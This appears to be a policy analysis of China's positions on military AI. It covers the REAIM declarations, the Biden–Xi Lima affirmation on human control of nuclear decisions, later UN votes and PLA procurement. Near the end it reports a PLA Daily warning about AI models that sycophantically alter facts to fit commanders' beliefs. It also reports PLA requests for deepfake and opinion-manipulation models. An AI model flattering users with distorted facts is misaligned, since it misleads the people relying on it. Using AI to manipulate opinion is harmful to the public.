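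The United States also declined to sign in A Coruña. At the summit, 35 of the 85 states present signed, and ten more have joined since. Some delegates blamed uncertainty about relations between Washington and Europe, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Horowitz and Kahn noted that the American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in Seoul. Because most states in A Coruña did not sign at the summit, China's refusal there is less informative than its refusal in Seoul, where about two thirds of the states represented signed.

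| Text | American text? | Nuclear clause? | What states would disclose | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | No | No | Good practices and lessons learned | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | "Appropriate information" on how they apply it | Did not join |
| Seoul, September 2024 | No, but acknowledges the declaration | Yes | Good practices and lessons learned | Declined |
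| A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | National policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review; possibly visits | Declined |

Some common explanations can't account for all four decisions, though four is a small number to test a theory on, particularly when China explained so little.

### American authorship and the United Nations

The declaration's American authorship is a convincing reason for China to have stayed out of the declaration itself. Endorsing states promise to promote its measures to the rest of the world, so China would have had to promote principles adapted from those of the Pentagon and NATO, two weeks after Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It would also have joined a group that the United States assembled and whose meetings the State Department hosted.

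One American official told Breaking Defense that the group was "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list", and the endorsers did include Libya, Malawi and Morocco. But the only nuclear-armed states on the November 2023 list were the United States, Britain and France. Pakistan, a close partner of China, had not joined the declaration by March 2024, according to Depp, but it endorsed the Seoul blueprint, including its nuclear clause, and later the A Coruña text. A government could evidently accept similar principles from the Netherlands and South Korea without joining the American declaration.

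China and the United States both endorsed the call to action in The Hague, so China does not always refuse to sign alongside the United States. In A Coruña, China declined to sign a text that the United States had not written and did not sign either. American authorship is therefore a good explanation for China's refusal to join the US declaration and a partial explanation for another refusal, but it does not explain the one in A Coruña.

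China's stated preference is to work through the United Nations, as it recommended at the Hague summit, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. When the declaration gained its first endorsers that November, analysts told the South China Morning Post that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*).

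China does prefer to work through the UN, but it still endorsed the Hague text, which also came from outside the UN. States could work both inside and outside the UN. RSIS points out that the Netherlands and South Korea took ideas from the summits to the General Assembly and sponsored its resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025.

The argument is somewhat stronger for 2026 than for February 2023, when the General Assembly had no process on military AI as a whole. By 2026 it had one, and China had sent it a paper, so Chinese diplomats might reasonably have thought that they no longer needed REAIM. Still, the A Coruña text explicitly welcomed a role for REAIM as a complement to other initiatives, and China has also abstained on resolutions inside the UN. China's preference for discussing limits at the UN is a poor guide to which limits it will accept.

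### Secrecy and concrete commitments

REAIM's requests for openness became more specific between the Hague and A Coruña summits. The Hague text encouraged states to help each other understand their national policies. By 2026 governments were suggesting that states share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, explore visits to facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. China endorsed the vaguest request but not the most detailed one, which is consistent with a desire for secrecy.

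However, governments could have accepted every request and still disclosed little. The measures in A Coruña were voluntary, and states would share information only "where consistent with national security". Under the declaration, each government would decide what information was "appropriate". China could have published a two-page policy and claimed to comply.

Joining the declaration would have led to awkward questions for China. At regular meetings of endorsing states, other governments could have asked which Chinese officials oversee high-consequence systems, or how the PLA tests software that keeps learning. A government with little to publish would stand out more inside such a group than outside it. This is a plausible reason to stay away, but I know of no Chinese official who has given it.

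The texts also moved from describing problems to recommending what armies should do about them. In Seoul the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said The Hague had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now getting "more towards action", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. By A Coruña the recommendations included audit trails, incident reports and a designated official for responsible AI. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even though the text was not binding.

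China may have stayed out of the US declaration because it did not want other governments to measure the PLA against a list that China had not written. Its record fits this explanation better than an objection to any single clause. It accepted the one text that was almost entirely general, and it probably did not object to training or accountability as such, because it had asked for both in 2021.

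### Jin Liang and the room to develop

The *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang explained the A Coruña refusal much more fully than any official did. Besides the complaints about vagueness and the lead of early starters, Jin wrote that the text could entrench Western dominance, according to Geopolitechs. Jin also argued that China needs to preserve space for its own research, development and deployment while it catches up.

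That is an admission that China wants military freedom, and the word "deployment" shows what kind. A country could want freedom to research while planning to field only weapons under close human control, but wanting freedom to deploy means wanting to decide later, without outside rules, which systems its forces will use.

Jin explained the American refusal in nearly the same way. He wrote that the United States feared rules would slow its technology and restrict how it could be deployed, and that it wanted to keep its options open on autonomous weapons. Jin presented this as a strategy for preserving dominance but treated China's wish for freedom as a matter of sovereignty. Despite the different labels, the two governments were doing much the same thing, the United States to stay ahead and China to catch up.

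Jin complained that the text was too vague and lacked binding force, but also that it might constrain China unfairly. These complaints are in some tension, because a vague, voluntary text can't constrain an army very much. They are consistent only if China feared that rivals would apply political pressure by interpreting the loose principles in their own favour and then accusing China of violating them.

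Jin's most persuasive point is that China and the United States each fear holding back while the other cheats, because compliance is so hard to check. Jin called this a prisoner's dilemma, and so did Brekelmans, speaking to Reuters about the same summit. This could explain why a government that sincerely wanted limits would still refuse to accept them alone. The explanation fits A Coruña well, since the United States also stayed out, but it fits Seoul poorly because the United States had endorsed the blueprint there and China could have matched it.

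Jin does not speak for the government, but admitting that China wants military freedom goes against its interest in looking restrained. That makes this motive more believable than the complaints about Western bias.

A desire for military freedom is consistent with all three refusals, and with the Hague endorsement, because that text would have limited almost nothing. But the texts China refused would not have limited much more. The United States had endorsed the Seoul blueprint and written the declaration while expanding its own military AI. If China's leaders understood how weak these documents were, they must have either been protecting the PLA from later demands or cared more about who was writing the rules.

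The refusals are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the positioning argument. A government that wanted only a good reputation could have signed all four documents for the credit and then ignored them, but China declined to sign three. It also passed up an easy chance to show restraint at A Coruña, where Li Chijiang asked every country to keep its weapons under human control but did not endorse even voluntary steps for putting such principles into practice.

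## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI and nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They were in Lima for an Asia-Pacific summit, and Biden had nine weeks left in office. Neither leader signed anything. Their agreement is a single sentence that each government included in its own account of the meeting.

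A year earlier, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had asked armed forces only for a responsible attitude. The Lima sentence is more precise because it says that humans must keep control of a particular decision.

### How China came to agree

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised in a UN working paper to keep humans in control of their nuclear decisions. Shanahan, a retired American general, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the paper did not mention AI. But by February 2023 the United States had put the same promise into the first version of its declaration on military AI. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the promise too.

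Later that month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to hold at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. The delegations issued no joint statement. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology.

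China remained reluctant for most of the year. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear decisions. But the two governments co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI, and both later cited this cooperation as groundwork for what the leaders said in Lima.

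After the meeting, a reporter asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan said the two sides had this agreement now but had not had it at Woodside, and added, "I'll leave it to you to fill in the gaps" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

China may have agreed in Lima partly because the promise was narrower than the one it had declined two months earlier. The Seoul text covered every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, while the leaders in Lima mentioned only the decision itself. This change in wording may explain China's agreement as well as a change of mind in Beijing would. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because China also had reason to dislike other passages in the Seoul blueprint.

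### The readouts, word for word

A readout is a government's own published account of a meeting. The White House issued one for the Lima meeting. China issued a main readout, in Chinese and English, and then an overview from its Foreign Ministry spokesperson that covered AI more fully.

| Text | On nuclear weapons | On military AI | On AI risks and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | The leaders "affirmed the need" for human control | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Address the risks, improve safety |
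| China's main readout, English | The presidents "stressed the need" for human control | Nothing | Nothing |
| China's main readout, Chinese | The presidents believed that humans "should" keep control | Nothing | Nothing |
| Foreign Ministry overview | The presidents "affirmed the need" for human control | "Adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" | Deal with the risks, make AI safer |

All three English texts use the same key phrase, "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They are the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the main Chinese readout that Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints beside it, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Two governments are unlikely to choose the same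 ten words by chance, so officials had almost certainly negotiated them.

Chinese readers could easily have missed the promise. The Chinese-language report by Xinhua's 韩 and 杨 puts it in the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, after the UN resolutions and the hope that AI will benefit everyone, whereas the White House gave it a separate sentence.

That sentence does not mention artificial intelligence, and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows what prompted it. Taken literally, the promise also covers simpler automation, such as a trigger that launches missiles whenever certain sensors go off, because that would also take the decision away from humans.

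The accounts differ more on the second military sentence. The Foreign Ministry's overview uses the phrase "a prudent and responsible attitude", which also appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the White House version is similar. China probably supplied this sentence, and the United States could easily accept it because it requires so little.

China's main readout leaves out that sentence and the references to AI's risks and safety, but the Foreign Ministry's overview, dated the following day, confirmed the missing sentence. Someone who read only the main readout might have concluded that Xi had agreed to nothing on military AI beyond nuclear weapons. An omission from one Chinese text is therefore poor evidence that China disagreed with what the other side reported.

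The overview also notes that Xi met Biden "upon request", which suggests that the Americans were the ones who wanted something. In the main readout, Xi lectures Biden on keeping promises, saying that China "has always honored its words" and that the United States would hurt itself by saying one thing and doing another. That makes it slightly more embarrassing for China to go back on anything in the same document.

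### What "the decision to use" covers

The promise clearly rules out a machine that decides by itself to start a nuclear war, but it limits other uses of AI in a nuclear force much less.

Shanahan lists five functions that American doctrine includes in nuclear command and control. China may divide the work differently, but any nuclear power has to do all of it. The examples and judgements in the table are illustrative.

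| Function | What AI might do | Would this break the Lima promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing forces | Schedule repairs, decide where to move missile launchers | No |
| Planning | Select targets and draft plans of attack | No, if a person later decides whether to carry them out |
| Monitoring the situation | Judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile | No |
| Making decisions | Recommend a response to the leader | No, but making the choice itself would |
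| Directing forces | Transmit the order, steer the weapon to its target | Probably not, once a person has decided |

Early warning is probably the most dangerous of these omissions. Software could report with 97% confidence that forty missiles are on their way, leaving a leader eight minutes to respond. If the leader ordered a counter-attack and the report turned out to be false, the software's error would be the main cause of the war. The government would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision.

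People also tend to trust machines too much, especially when they are frightened and short of time. Shanahan warns that errors could spread from one connected system to another before anybody notices. The leader might not know that AI was involved. For instance, an intelligence officer could use a language model to summarise reports about enemy troop movements, and the summary could influence advice on nuclear options without anyone mentioning the model.

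The promise also doesn't cover target selection, for a similar reason. A leader who approves a plan with 200 targets will not have checked each one. If software chose them, the leader still decides whether to attack but has less control over what the attack destroys.

The type of delivery vehicle can affect when the decision to use a nuclear weapon is made. Launching an ordinary ballistic missile practically settles that it will explode, but a nuclear-armed underwater drone could wait near an enemy coast for weeks. It is unclear whether its government would have decided to use a nuclear weapon when the drone left port or would decide only when it attacked. If sending it out counts as the decision, the government could let a machine choose the moment of the explosion without breaking the promise.

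The hardest question is whether humans keep control if they delegate the decision to a computer in advance. A leader could order a computer to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the capital and nobody answered for an hour. One could argue that a human had made the decision when giving the order, or that nobody was in control when the missiles flew. Biden and Xi did not say which view was right. An earlier example is Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation after a strike had killed the leadership, though human officers seem to have kept control of the last step.

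The Lima promise also doesn't cover AI that threatens another country's nuclear forces without being part of any country's nuclear command. Shanahan describes software that tracks mobile missile launchers or submarines so well that their owner fears losing them in a first strike and has more reason to launch early. This should worry China in particular, since its arsenal is much smaller than the American one and it relies partly on mobile launchers.

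American policy at the time was somewhat broader, because it also applied to steps before and after the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima sentence does not mention. On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the meeting, Biden's administration published rules on the use of AI for national security. Liang (2024) reported in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that they forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, and that they allowed no waivers. The rules still let AI analyse warning data, provided that people stayed involved.

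### Did the promise cost China anything?

Sullivan told reporters that "you need to start somewhere" and that human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons was a straightforward place to begin. He did not think anybody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to agree on "basically anything" about either technology. He did not predict any further steps and had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would follow up on the agreement.

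He also distinguished nuclear risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes, from arms control, which covers how many weapons each side has and where it keeps them. The distinction probably helped China to agree. Beijing has long refused to discuss limits on its arsenal while the American and Russian ones are so much larger, and the Lima sentence doesn't mention numbers.

The promise was arguably important. It was China's first such statement, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), and it came from Xi, who commands the armed forces. China published it in two languages, so foreign governments can quote it back to China without relying on an American version. They began to do so at the General Assembly within about a year.

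But neither side seems to have given anything up by making this promise, and both should find it easy to keep. The United States had already bound its own agencies to a wider rule. Ten months after Lima, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making. The Communist Party wants no weapon to act without orders, so it had its own reasons to have humans make such decisions.

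The promise is also almost impossible to check. Satellite images can't show whether an officer in an underground command post is making a decision or merely confirming one that a computer has made. If China broke the promise in secret, it would face no penalty unless a spy or a defector revealed the breach.

If China gave up nothing by making the promise, its long delay is odd. Beijing may have feared that any joint statement about nuclear weapons would lead to arms control talks, or it may have held the promise back to trade for something else. Both reasons would be diplomatic, and we could infer little from them about China's plans for its missiles. Alternatively, the PLA may not have decided how far to automate its nuclear command and may have wanted to keep the choice open. In that case, Xi's promise in Lima would have ruled out an option the PLA was still considering.

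China's fear of arms control talks is the best-supported explanation. It fits GZERO Media's account of the months before Lima, and Chinese officials were still resisting such talks in 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in April Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry dismissed an American proposal for multilateral talks on nuclear arms and strategic stability, saying that China had "no interest" in it. The PLA may have had undisclosed plans, but no public evidence points to them.

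The promise might become harder to keep over time. Shanahan thinks that without agreements or accepted norms, states will become more likely to put AI directly into their nuclear systems. If warning times shrank, some officers would probably argue for a faster, more automatic response, and colleagues who disagreed could point to what Xi had affirmed. In the United States, the principle seems to have outlasted Biden's presidency. Shanahan records that in March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told senators that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

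The Lima agreement is decent evidence that China does not want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons, but weak evidence of restraint in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that China wanted the option it gave up. It also does not cover drones, ships or other conventional weapons, where automation is much more tempting.

### Later texts on AI in nuclear command

China had a chance to go further on 1 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The resolution took note of what China and the United States had affirmed on 16 November 2024, quoted the shared phrase, and urged other states to make similar declarations.

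The Assembly then asked for considerably more than the two presidents had promised.

| | Lima affirmation | General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|
| What humans control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The whole command, control and communications system |
| National policy | Nothing | Nuclear powers should adopt and publish one |
| Explaining how it works | Nothing | Governments should voluntarily tell relevant forums, where security allows |
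| Legal force | None | None |

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* lists China, India and Pakistan among the states that abstained. France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and North Korea voted against.

China's abstention was consistent with its promise, because a government can keep a human in charge of the final decision and still object to a rule covering every radar and radio link that supports that decision. But the abstention suggests that China was unwilling to extend the Lima principle to those systems, or to publish how it applies the principle to its own forces. Publishing would have required little, since each government would have written its own policy and left out whatever it considered secret.

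China looks less unusual when compared with the other nuclear powers. The Assembly's resolution also noted a British and French promise of human control, so it praised four governments by name, but none of them voted for it. Russia argued that the nuclear states should first discuss the subject among themselves. The three Western powers complained that the resolution left out the ways AI could benefit nuclear command.

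RSIS adds that China's reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear powers but does not quote China's explanation. If China shared the Western complaint, that would mean it also sees some use for AI in nuclear command. The Lima agreement allows such uses as long as a person makes the final decision.

China has generally been less hostile to such resolutions than the United States has been since Trump returned to office. When the First Committee approved the nuclear text in November 2025, it also approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. Klare reported that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against this one with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. China did not vote against either text. The Assembly put AI in nuclear command back on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

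The subject came up again in New York in April and May 2026, at a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries renounce nuclear weapons under this treaty, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, promise to pursue disarmament. Those who wanted the final document to call for human control over nuclear command included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Russia called the reference unnecessary and that it was dropped from the draft.

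Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question open to use in bargaining. That may be too broad, since InDepthNews reported that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts, which implies that China had not objected, at least openly. But Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on nuclear weapons from the draft. China may have been content to let Russia object, though none of these accounts gives China's position on the AI paragraph.

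The conference never voted on the draft. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, judged that there was no consensus, largely because of a dispute over a sentence on Iran, and did not put the text forward. Even a paragraph that every country supported would have failed along with the rest of the document.

### Has the promise widened since Lima?

During a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The list of results that China published afterwards, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is more practical and places AI seventh. The governments agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

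The list does not mention human control or any military use of AI, and it mentions nuclear weapons only to say that Iran should not develop them. It adds that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the Chinese statement as light on details.

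An incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese drone behaved strangely near an American ship, an official could quickly explain that the software had failed. But China has not said whether the channel covers armed forces, and it may be meant mainly for civilian accidents and cyberattacks. It would also be just as useful to governments that had no intention of limiting their weapons, because they too would want to avoid an accidental war.

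Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and this time the accounts differed. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on a role for humans in military decisions, and called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at some length.

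He gave at least three versions of the agreement in that interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The promise about "any" decision would reach far beyond nuclear weapons, to cases such as a loitering munition choosing which truck to hit, and might require both countries to redesign weapons they are building. The promise about launching major operations would change almost nothing, because no government starts an invasion without people being involved. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" the leaders affirmed in Lima.

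China's account contains none of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention armed forces, and it attributes the view to Xi alone. Xinhua did mark a joint decision elsewhere in the report, where it wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Trump's remarks, as Xinhua summarised them, do not mention AI.

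Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) likewise described contrasting approaches in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for human control. The leaders could still have agreed on a narrow military point, but the news reports do not suggest that they agreed about AI in general.

| | Nuclear decisions, Lima | Human role in military decisions, Shenzhen |
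|---|---|---|
| American account | One sentence in a written readout | Several versions in a television interview |
| Chinese account | The same phrase, in the main readout and the overview | A general call for human control of AI |
| Whose view, in the Chinese account | Both presidents | Xi |
| Could others quote it back to China? | Yes, from China's own text | Only the general call |

Bessent's interview is good evidence that Trump's administration wants people to believe it obtained a promise, but weaker evidence that Xi gave one. Bessent had just returned from the trip and had a political interest in presenting it as a success. He may also have been summarising a loose exchange from memory, which would explain why the wording kept changing. Officials seldom invent such things entirely, so Trump and Xi probably discussed the subject.

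Bessent may be right even though Xinhua did not mention the rule he described. In 2024 China's main readout left out a sentence on military AI that its own Foreign Ministry then confirmed. Chinese officials could likewise have shortened their account of Shenzhen, or left out a promise that the PLA disliked. But China can more easily deny a promise that appears only in the American account. If an autonomous Chinese weapon killed people without any human involvement, Beijing could say that it had never accepted Bessent's rule, and no Chinese text would contradict it.

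So the two governments' written promise is no broader than it was in 2024. Xi's call for AI to stay under human control covers far more machines than the sentence agreed in Lima, but he didn't specify which decisions humans must make. China had already called for human control of weapons in 2021, so the general principle was not new.

It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue met in November. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session, even though Xi was calling for more communication on this subject. The Reuters report of Bessent's interview doesn't mention one either, though he discussed AI at length. Officials may have met without publicity, since a working meeting of diplomats attracts much less attention than a meeting of two presidents. If they did meet, they might not have discussed weapons, because the agreed topic was only the "risks and benefits" of AI.

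Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments could clear up the disagreement about Shenzhen at that meeting by publishing the same sentence on military decisions, as they did for nuclear weapons in Lima.

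## Do China's armed forces act as the statements say?

Chinese officers and military researchers argue in print about how far to trust AI, and some share worries with Western critics of autonomous weapons. They write mainly for Chinese readers, so their work reveals more about the PLA's thinking than a paper for a conference in Geneva does. But they seldom state their views directly. *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (Metcalf, 2022) explains that policy recommendations are the Communist Party's prerogative, so a PLA researcher worried about who is responsible for a machine's mistakes may just summarise Western scholars with the same worry. In 2021, scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology cited only foreign publications in an article on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons. They concluded that the best weapon at present combines a human with a machine.

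### Human control in a Party army

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) studied the Chinese debate using official, military and academic sources. They found that participants take ethics seriously but discuss it on their own political terms. Three principles recur in the debate: ethics tied to national sovereignty, human control led by the Party, and deliberate ambiguity.

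When ethics are tied to sovereignty, each country follows its own ethical framework rather than a common one. China's diplomats have written this idea into their texts. For example, the 2021 paper refers to "national or regional" ethical norms. Foreign governments can still accuse China of breaking the laws of war, which apply to every country, but they can hardly show that it has broken an ethical standard it sets for itself.

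Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson argue that ambiguity helps China balance international cooperation against national security. The five characteristics of a banned weapon are an example, because China can support a treaty that uses them and still build almost any weapon. It is harder to prove that the ambiguity is deliberate than that it is useful.

The principle of Party-led control matters most for interpreting the statements, because "human control" can mean two things. Western campaigners usually want a person to consider whether an attack is lawful and whom it might kill. The Party also needs to be sure its army will obey. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) explains that inside a PLA unit, a Party committee oversees major decisions and the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar.

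When China asks for weapons to stay under human control, it may be asking mainly for obedience. Metcalf found that the PLA treats military ethics as a political matter, in which good conduct follows from the Party's guidance. But political control doesn't necessarily protect civilians, since a missile that destroys exactly the apartment block its commander chose is under complete control. A drone programmed to abort whenever its cameras detect children would protect civilians, yet a commissar might object that its software could override an order.

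However, the PLA's own articles on AI ethics do not fit this interpretation perfectly. None of those Metcalf discussed mentioned the Party. In a 2021 column in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, a writer named Hong argued that humans must keep the "right to fire", citing the law of war and the civilians American drones had killed. The American examples were convenient, and Metcalf suggests that the Party's role may be too obvious to need mentioning. Still, humane arguments circulate inside the PLA, and its officers can use them.

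### How far Chinese officers trust machines

Hong was replying to another writer, Liang, who expected unmanned systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting. The newspaper printed both views and endorsed neither. Because the Party vets what the paper publishes, Metcalf took this as a sign that the PLA was undecided.

PLA Daily usually says that AI cannot replace commanders. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes this as a promise the newspaper has made for years and may no longer be able to keep. The distrust of machines is partly practical. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. For example, a commander who already believed that an enemy was about to attack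 might get an AI summary that supported that belief.

The PLA also trains for such failures. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that its troops learn to disguise vehicles from an enemy's software and feed it false data, and that leaders drill their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong. An army that practises fooling AI has a selfish reason to keep people checking its own systems. This makes the promise of human control more believable, but only while officers think their judgement is better than the software's.

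Some senior officers want to give software a larger role in command. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who directs the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* in 2026 that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the same issue, researchers from two PLA universities gave software the more modest role of helping commanders process information and draw up plans. An earlier article, which CNA summarised in 2022, treated keeping a "human in the loop" as an intermediate stage in the command of autonomous weapons. If that view became policy, it would be hard to reconcile with China's request that weapons always remain under human control.

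Much of this argument is about speed. DroneXL reported that PLA Daily ran at least four articles between July and November 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom. One said forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level". It proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards, with major operations staying under central command. Two air force researchers described how Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike a target without asking, if it is in their assigned area and they already have the authority.

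All this would delegate decisions to people, so it fits China's statements. But the Party may be reluctant to give junior officers that much freedom, and software is another way to speed up decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) notes that the PLA sees AI tools as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. A military that doubts its officers might also doubt machines, but it could come to prefer them because headquarters can set a program's rules in advance, which it can't do with an officer.

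### What the PLA builds and buys

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in July 2026 that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system". He called combat capability the ultimate test of modernisation, according to Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*. Xi's instruction sets no limit on what the machines may decide. It does not contradict anything China's diplomats have told other governments, because they have openly said that China is pursuing intelligentization.

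The September 2025 military parade in Beijing focused on unmanned vehicles and aircraft, including autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In November 2026, state television gave new details of the GJ-11, a stealth drone that one commentator estimated to weigh more than ten tonnes at take-off (Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026)). These aircraft show how much China is investing, but not who would choose their targets. Kania (2020) points out in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation* that nobody can judge a drone's autonomy by its appearance. On the public evidence, these drones are consistent with China's statements, because a person could approve every shot.

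Three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, can reportedly fly by themselves and identify and locate targets (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). An operator may still have to order the attack. If they can attack without that order, they would still fall outside the ban China proposes, but within the definition it did not block in September 2026. They would also breach the 2021 request for human suspension "at any time" if China took that literally and the operator had no way to call them back.

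In March 2026, state television showed a complete demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a drone swarm from one ground vehicle and commands it from another. That September, a research institute of the state-owned firm CETC wrote that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application" of swarms, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026). The institute listed planning and decision-making among the abilities of an effective swarm. It also warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being much use in battle.

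China can easily point to the command vehicle when asked about human control. A supervisor in the vehicle could satisfy the general statements without assessing any individual target. Whether Atlas meets the stricter request depends on what the drones do when they lose contact, which a televised demonstration would not necessarily show.

**Decision support and targeting.** Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, and studied those on command, intelligence and targeting. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news and social media, or to help commanders plan a response to major events.

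Most of the targeting requests were for software to find, identify and track targets, and a few were for software to assess the damage afterwards. Such software leaves the choice of weapon and the attack to somebody else, so it is consistent with both the 2021 paper and the Lima affirmation on nuclear weapons. The forecasting tools are harder to reconcile with China's request that countries prevent miscalculation. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways to signal to a rival that interprets events through such software. The PLA might reply that better information prevents mistakes.

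The sharpest conflict between China's statements and the PLA's plans is over online manipulation, not weapons. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. Yet the PLA has asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that collects material in at least ten languages, swaps faces in videos and generates false scenes with sound. It has also asked for language models that would study people's online activity and find ways to influence them.

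It is hard to think of a use for the requested system as a whole that would respect Xi's text. Some of these tools may be for defence or research, though, and the PLA also wanted software to detect fakes. Buying a deepfake system also does not break a promise about how to use AI. Beijing could say that Taiwan is not another country, and one request was for portable systems in Tibet, which is part of China, but these points only address interference abroad and would not justify manipulating public opinion.

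In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of "full autonomy", including targeted strikes. A month earlier, Kania notes, China had told a UN meeting that it wanted a binding instrument "to prevent automated killing by machines". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, made a similar complaint in 2022, after China had asked countries to limit the spread of military AI, and added that China's military owned some of the firms. The advertisements may have exaggerated, and China never said which exports it would stop. But if the claims were true, the sales went against what China was asking of other countries.

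### What the procurement evidence can't show

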